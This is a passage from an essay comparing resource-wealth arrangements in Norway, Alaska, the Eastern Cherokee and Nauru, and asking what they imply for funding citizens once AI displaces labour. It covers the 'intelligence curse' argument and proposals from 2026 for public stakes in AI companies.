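Holte may be right that the fund makes it easier for ministers to approve doubtful projects, but his evidence can't show how productive Norway would have been without it. His complaint is also very different from the usual fears about oil states. Norwegians still vote, pay high taxes and argue in public about whether their government spends too much.

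### Casino money in Cherokee families

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians is a self-governing tribe in North Carolina. It opened a large casino in 1997 and pays half the profits to its members in equal shares, twice a year. The tribal government spends the other half. In the early years each adult got about $4,000 a year. The tribe holds each child's share in trust until age 18, or 21 for those who don't finish high school.

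Researchers at Duke University happened to have been following 1,420 local children since 1993, about a quarter of them Native American. The payments went to every Cherokee family but to none of their non-Native neighbours. Children who were 9 when the study began spent more years at home after the payments started than those who were 13. Researchers could therefore compare younger and older Cherokee children, and make the same comparison among non-Native children to account for other changes in the area.

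Jane Costello and her colleagues reported the first results in 2003. Before the casino opened, poor children had more psychiatric symptoms than others. Among Native American children whose families then rose out of poverty, behavioural problems such as aggression and defiance fell to about the level of children who had never been poor. Anxiety and depression did not change. Parents seemed to be supervising their children more closely, perhaps because the parents were under less strain.

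In a 2010 study, Randall Akee, Costello and others found that among the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year gave children about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also made 16- and 17-year-olds 22 percent less likely to have committed a minor crime. Jones and Marinescu note that the parents didn't work less. Costello's group also found fewer alcohol and cannabis problems in early adulthood among those who were youngest when the payments began.

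The gain in schooling may not come from family income alone, because a teenager who finished high school could collect several years of saved payments at 18 instead of waiting until 21. The casino also brought jobs and paid for tribal services, and the comparison with non-Native neighbours only partly separates their effects from those of the payments. Some of the effects were bad. Children from the poorest families gained weight as young adults, and Tim Bruckner and colleagues found more accidental deaths in months when the tribe made large payments.

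In a 2020 study, Akee and a different group of co-authors matched the families to electoral rolls. The payments had no effect on whether parents voted, which fits the lottery studies. But children from poorer families became more likely to vote as adults, which narrowed the gap between them and children from richer families. The researchers think the money helped the children develop skills and habits that later made voting easier. If so, a secure income can make people more politically active, but only a generation later and partly through schools, which need continued funding.

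### How Nauru lost its fortune

Nauru is a Pacific island of about eight square miles, much of which once consisted of high-grade phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser. Britain, Australia and New Zealand controlled the mining for decades and sold the phosphate cheaply to their own farmers. Nauru became independent in 1968 and took over the industry in 1970. For a while its income per person was among the highest in the world.

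Nauruans knew the phosphate would run out in about a generation. They divided the proceeds among the government, the landowners and trusts meant to support the island afterwards. The government charged no income tax, provided free health care and schooling, and employed a large share of citizens. Workers from Kiribati, Tuvalu and China did much of the mining.

Around 1990 Nauru's trusts held more than a billion Australian dollars, but by the early 2000s roughly nine-tenths of it was gone. The trustees had bought hotels and office towers, some of them badly run, and Nauru had also financed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. As phosphate income fell, governments kept spending and borrowed against the trusts' property. The public saw few reliable accounts, so voters had little chance to object in time. In 2004 creditors took over the trusts' Australian buildings,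 including a Melbourne skyscraper. The national bank had also failed, and many people lost access to their savings.

Mining has left most of the island's interior as bare limestone pinnacles. Nauru has since relied heavily on fishing licences, foreign aid and payments from Australia for holding asylum seekers. It introduced an income tax in 2014, long after the mining income had gone. The next year it set up a new trust fund, this time with foreign donors on the governing committee and a ban on withdrawals for about twenty years.

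Nauruans' health was bad even while they were rich. When researchers tested islanders in the mid-1970s, about a third of adults had diabetes, one of the highest rates ever recorded. Imported food and the end of fishing and gardening probably contributed. But obesity and diabetes are also very common on Pacific islands that never had phosphate, so Nauru is weak evidence that unearned income ruins health.

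### Four rules side by side

People who want public funds to hold shares in AI companies often cite Alaska or Norway, and Nauru is the obvious warning. The table lists some differences that might explain why Nauru's fund failed and the others survived.

| | Who owns the asset | Who can change the rule | Tax on citizens | Elected institutions before the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | The state | Voters, for the principal; the legislature and governor, for the dividend | Federal income tax, but no state income tax since 1980 | Yes |
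| Norway | The state | A majority in parliament | High | Yes, by about 150 years |
| Eastern Cherokee | The tribe | The tribal government, with federal approval | Federal income tax, including on the payments | Yes |
| Nauru | Landowners and the state | The government of the day | No income tax until 2014 | Yes, but with little power until independence |

Nauru had a parliament throughout the years when its money disappeared, so elected institutions aren't enough to protect a fund. A fund can last without a local income tax, since Alaska has had no state income tax for more than forty years. Of the three rules that survived, Norway's has the weakest legal protection, but Norway has public accounts, a large civil service and many people who complain when the government takes too much.

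The best explanation for Alaska's success seems to be that it locked away the principal, and for Nauru's failure, that governments could borrow against it. Even this is a guess, because only one of the four cases failed and any of the table's four columns could matter, alone or in combination. Writers also pick these cases because they turned out so well or so badly.

Nauru's small size alone might explain why it lost its resource wealth. It had fewer than 10,000 people when the money was coming in, hardly any of them had managed investments before, and plenty of foreigners were eager to advise them.

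## What carries over to an economy run by AI

Some people expect AI to leave most of humanity powerless and others expect it to make nearly everyone rich, and both groups cite oil states. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine fear a future like Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president keeps the oil money. Barnett and colleagues expect something more like Qatar. Both sides think wages will collapse, but they disagree about whether the people who own or tax the machines will keep paying everyone else.

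### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Drago and Laine argued that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and because they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. A government that relies on taxes gains from good schools, roads and courts because they make people more productive. Silicon Valley companies similarly give engineers free meals and laundry because good engineers can leave.

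AI that could do everybody's job would remove the first reason. Governments would get their money from AI companies and businesses that use AI, and educating people would no longer pay for itself. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse and expect it to be worse than the curse they associate with oil. Oil runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has a reason to train its people for other work, and oil states still need human soldiers and clerks. AI would not run out and could replace the soldiers and clerks too. A country that spent heavily on its people might also fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

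Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of it in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They would take it as a sign that the curse has begun if AI companies' taxes reached shares like those of oil.

Laine had argued earlier that capital will matter more once labour matters less. At present, even a rich investor struggles to turn money into results, because he has to find talented people, recognise their talent and persuade them to work on his project instead of their own. With enough computing power, he could instead run thousands of copies of an AI system as good as the best researcher. Laine's main worry is that nobody could rise through talent any more, so whoever was rich and powerful when AI took over the work might stay that way. He is less worried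 about hunger, because he thinks governments could afford a basic income.

### Qatar for everyone

Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they are not neutral. Their strongest evidence is the growth of the welfare state. Today's rich countries spent less than 10 percent of national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes in the early twentieth century, and now spend between 15 and 35 percent. The rich would presumably have preferred lower taxes, so Barnett and colleagues conclude that the rich have less political power than many people think.

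Barnett and colleagues compare adult work with child labour. Machines made families rich enough to manage without their children's wages, and governments then banned most child labour and provided schools. They expect societies to release adults from work in a similar way.

By one calculation, if the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, Social Security could start at 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. The calculation is plausible. The payments would cost about $40 trillion a year, or 13 percent of the larger economy, compared with the 5 percent that Social Security takes now. But more than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of them on wages. If wages collapsed, revenue would not keep up with the economy unless Congress taxed companies, wealth or consumption much more heavily, and the owners of AI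 would have a huge amount of money at stake in that vote.

### Whether votes are enough

The growth of social spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments also needed healthy workers and willing soldiers at the time. We can't tell from it how much they would have spent on people they didn't need. The decline of child labour is weaker evidence for a similar reason. Schools turned children into more productive workers, and their parents had jobs and votes.

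American pensioners are better evidence for Barnett and colleagues' argument. They had little to withhold in 1981 and still stopped the proposed cuts. But the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw one themselves, whereas the owners of AI companies would have no such reason to support a payment to everyone else. On the other hand, the recipients of that payment would make up nearly the whole electorate.

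As long as voters choose the government, it is more likely to let payments fall behind, or to cut off one unpopular group at a time, than to impoverish most voters at once. But voters might lose that power. Kuwait's emir suspended an elected assembly by decree, and few people protested.

The two sides are partly talking about different populations. Barnett and colleagues are confident mainly about citizens of rich democracies, and Drago and Laine accept that a strong democracy can escape the curse, as Norway did. But Laine says only about 13 percent of the world's people live in a liberal democracy.

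For everybody else, the most useful comparison may be the one Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog make between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Drago and Laine cite. Both countries had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan had fought a long rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make rulers much less afraid of revolts.

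### An oil ministry or a handful of taxpayers

The government of an oil state usually owns the oil, but private companies own most advanced AI. A government that wanted the income from AI would have to tax those companies, and would come to depend on them.

Suppose five AI companies each pay 12 percent of a government's revenue, while ordinary citizens together pay 5 percent. If one company moved abroad, the government would lose more than twice as much as if every citizen refused to pay. If rulers listen to the people whose taxes they need, they would listen to the companies' owners.

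The government could respond as oil producers did in the 1970s, by taking most of the profits or the companies themselves. That would free it from the companies but make it much more like an oil state. The United States and China might manage this, but most countries have no leading AI company to seize.

Both possibilities assume that a few companies make enormous profits. In a speech reported in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that much depends on competition. If AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", its benefits could spread widely, as the internet's did. There would then be less rent to capture, and governments could tax sales and profits across thousands of businesses. If a few companies win, the gains would go mostly to their owners.

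The price of computing has fallen for decades, which favours the optimistic case. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, now costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since. Better AI models have made each chip more valuable. Chip owners are collecting economic rent for now, though competition from new factories could eventually eliminate it.

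### Machines instead of helots and soldiers

Other leisured groups lived on the work of people who might have preferred to stop. Spartans trained for war partly because they feared the helots, and Gulf governments tie migrants' residence permits to their jobs. A society served by machines could do without this coercion, unless AI systems had interests of their own. That would be a moral advantage over Qatar, but it wouldn't make citizens safer from their own rulers. It might even make them less safe, because a ruler with a subject population to control has a reason to keep some citizens armed and loyal.

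Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would probably matter more. Every ruler so far has needed thousands of people to carry out orders, and some of them might refuse, as the shah's oil workers did. Laine notes that a leader with an AI army would need far fewer people's cooperation, but also that software could enforce limits on the army more strictly than custom does now, so AI could make a coup either easier or harder. The history of oil states can't settle this because they have all relied on human soldiers and officials.

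### What has happened to jobs so far

American workers' share of income fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). A separate measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) says 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

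AI can't have caused most of this drop. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the Bureau's figure has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so most of the drop came before companies had AI that could replace many workers. Some economists also think accounting changes created much of the long-run decline.

Few people have lost their jobs to AI. Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, though he saw signs that AI was replacing some younger and less experienced workers. In a 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas said the share of Americans of prime working age with a job was close to the record high it reached in 2000. He said of AI's effect on employment that "you really have to squint to see anything happening".

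Imas is more worried about slow losses than sudden ones. Telephone companies took about twenty years to replace their operators with machines, and many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work. A sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be a national emergency, and governments acted quickly when COVID-19 pushed unemployment up. But people whose pay falls a little each year may get no help. The bannermen's stipends also shrank gradually, and decades passed before anyone proposed a serious remedy.

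### Work that people want people to do

Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, doubts that paid work will disappear. He argues in *What Will Be Scarce?* that people will spend more on goods and services they value partly because a human provides them. He calls this the relational sector, which includes nurses, teachers, therapists, chefs and performers. Starbucks, for example, automated much of its coffee-making, decided it had gone too far, and is now hiring more baristas. Its chief executive says hospitality and handwritten notes on cups keep customers in its cafés.

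This would continue an old pattern. Farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, because people who could buy enough food cheaply spent their extra money on other things. By one estimate, rising incomes account for more than three-quarters of such shifts between industries, and changing prices for the rest.

Imas also has experimental evidence that people will pay more for what others can't have. People paid 44 percent more for an art print made by a human if it was the only copy, but only 21 percent more for the only copy of a print made by AI. In another experiment, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. If that is typical, exempting everyone from work would end the stigma of not having a job, but people would still want what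 others can't have. They could compete for a table at a famous chef's restaurant, as courtiers competed to hand the king his shirt.

Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, told Patel that he expects most spending to go to what machines produce anyway. People have invented thousands of new things to buy since the distant past, when a Mongolian imagining automation might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and horses and would spend everything else on singers. Singers still get a negligible share of spending. AI could invent new products much faster. Imas accepts that the relational sector could grow a lot while labour's share of the economy falls towards zero.

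Relational work could add to people's unearned income but couldn't replace it. If people get M from dividends and public payments, they might spend a share h of their total income on one another's work. Ignoring savings and materials, their earnings W must then equal h × (M + W), so W = hM / (1 − h). With $40,000 of unearned income each, people who spend a fifth of their total income on one another's work will earn another $10,000 on average. If they spend half, they will earn another $40,000. But if the government halves the $40,000, earnings will also halve, because customers were spending that money.

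So relational work could give people something to do and a way to earn respect, but it wouldn't make them financially independent. Drago and Laine write that parents may well want a human to teach their children, but somebody still has to fund the school. Collier adds that people would probably get relational jobs through whom they knew, which would favour the well connected.

### Payments or property

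Imas also worries about a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. If people can't earn a living and depend on a government payment, whoever wins the next election controls their survival. He sees the same weakness in a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes to a guaranteed minimum. But cash schemes can help as soon as a law takes effect.

The alternative he discusses is universal basic capital, which gives each person shares of their own. A government can reduce a payment just by not raising it while prices rise, but to take back shares it would have to confiscate property from millions of owners. The bannermen who farmed at Shuangcheng kept their advantage for years after other bannermen's stipends had ended. But the samurai also received property, and many soon lost it in bad investments. A fund that people can't sell or borrow against would prevent this, but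 it would also remove some of the freedom that makes property attractive.

Somebody also has to choose which shares people get. If a government gave everyone stock in Anthropic, an unknown robotics company could then take over the market. Trammell suggests using a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, to buy shares for everybody. This would spread the risk and avoid seizing particular companies just because they are famous.

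Fast growth also makes the size of the payment a problem. Social Security pensions rise with prices, which protects what they can buy. But suppose an income that rises only with prices starts at 30 percent of the average and the economy grows by 10 percent a year per person. After thirty years it will be less than 2 percent of the average, even if nobody cuts it. Recipients may live well if machines make most things cheap, but they will be unable to compete with owners of AI for houses in good places or for political influence.

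A fixed share of output avoids this, and it also avoids the dilution that ruined the bannermen if AI income grows faster than the population. But payments fall when profits do. Alaska's formula reduced the swings by averaging five years of earnings. A government could also guarantee a minimum payment and add a share of output on top, though this works only if the government saves in good years.

### The funds on offer in 2026

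In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund, according to *Wind of change*. AI companies would voluntarily give shares to the fund, which would pay dividends to citizens. In June President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026)).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* says that supporters cite Alaska's fund as the model, and it values the stake at about $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. A 5 percent annual return would pay each person about $6 a year. Paying everyone $1,000 a year at that rate would require the stake's value to rise about 160-fold. OpenAI suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta could give similar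 stakes, but none had agreed.

In the most ambitious plan, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get votes and seats on their boards. According to Tom's Hardware, his office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. Those payments would take almost 5 percent of the fund each year. Under Norway's guideline of spending 3 percent a year, the dividend would be about $600.

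The bill has public support: Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent favoured making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. But Sanders wants both control over the companies and an income for the public, and these goals conflict. To keep its votes, the government would have to keep its shares, which would leave the whole fund in one industry. Norway's fund invests across the world so that a single industry's collapse can't ruin it. A one-time tax would also miss any company that later overtook today's leaders.

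An article in the British magazine Prospect warns that AI companies may be overvalued, because they invest in one another and then buy one another's products. It adds that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want those companies to succeed, and so might be reluctant to regulate them. This conflict of interest could be serious, because the same officials might have to decide whether to delay a dangerous product and whether voters get a larger dividend before the next election.

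Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, objects that all these proposals leave the shares with the government. In August 2025, for example, the government converted $8.9 billion of grants into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without new legislation. Intel's share price later rose almost sixfold, from $20.47 to about $120, but citizens have no right to any of the gain.

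| Proposal | What a citizen would get | Who could change it | Closest warning from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gift of 5% | About $6 a year at today's value | Not settled, and the company chooses whether to give | Benefits that last only while the giver is willing |
| Sanders's fund | $1,000 a year | Congress, by ordinary law | Alaska's dividend since 2016 |
| Stakes like the one in Intel | Nothing directly | Mostly the president and officials | Nauru, where the public couldn't easily see what happened to the money |
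| Basic income or negative income tax | A guaranteed minimum | Congress, by ordinary law | The bannermen's shrinking stipends |
| Shares for each person | Dividends and property | Congress could tax or seize them, but with more difficulty | Samurai who lost their bonds |

None of these proposals protects the money as well as Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's fund. An amendment to the US Constitution could, but three-quarters of the states would have to approve it. Safeguards that are easier to get include published accounts and a ban on borrowing against the fund, both of which Nauru lacked. Another is a rule that payments rise automatically unless legislators vote to stop them, which has benefited American pensioners.

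A large public fund could also create the problem it is meant to solve, because a government that lives on income from its own AI shares needs its citizens' taxes less. One answer is to pay all the income to citizens and then tax some of it back. The government would end up with the same money, but people would notice the tax. Experiments in Uganda suggest being taxed would make them somewhat more willing to punish officials who wasted the money. They still wouldn't have much leverage, because the government could stop the payments.

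### Who gets a share

Every American proposal is for Americans, although AI companies sell their products worldwide and trained them on writing from all over the world. The British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) calls in *A Piece of the Machine* for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the returns. Britain can afford to invest, but Imas warns that poorer countries may do worse, because many of them live by making goods for rich countries, and machines could make those goods instead. Their citizens would be like people in Jordan or Yemen who watched the Gulf get rich, but with less chance of finding work in the richer countries.

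Even in rich countries, a large dividend would give citizens the same reason Kuwaitis have to keep newcomers out, because immigrants without jobs would add little to the fund. Fast growth would make it easier to be generous, but a bigger share for each citizen would also make citizenship more valuable and give citizens more reason to restrict it.

The rule on who gets a share therefore needs more protection than the size of the payment, or a government could exclude people, as Kuwait's has done. A fund could copy Alaska by giving everyone a full share after a fixed period of residence, and go further by requiring a court's agreement before anyone loses a share. Neither rule would help people in countries without a fund.

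### Powers that don't come from a job

If people can no longer withhold labour or much tax, their influence will depend on other powers, chiefly the vote, which courts and independent organisations help to protect. Laws could also require humans to hold jobs where refusing an order matters, such as commanding troops, judging cases and running elections, even if machines would do the work more cheaply.

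Trammell thinks such rules would only delay the change, because he expects AI-run governments to outcompete the others if they work much better. A country might lose some efficiency by keeping human judges and generals, but rich countries already accept similar losses from juries, elections and parliaments that can block a budget. The rules are most at risk in the armed forces, where a government might fear that a rival without human officers would react faster.

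Countries could reduce that danger without slowing every decision by letting AI systems handle fast defensive tasks but building them so that no single leader could use them against the country's own citizens. Such use could, for example, require approval from a court and the legislature. Software's ability to enforce rules strictly, which Laine points out, would then work in citizens' favour, but only if outsiders could check the software and nobody could secretly change it.

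These protections will be easier to win while governments still need people, as Kuwait's ruling family did after the Iraqi invasion. Most Americans still have jobs and pay taxes on their wages, which gives them much more bargaining power over the rules for AI income than they would have without jobs.
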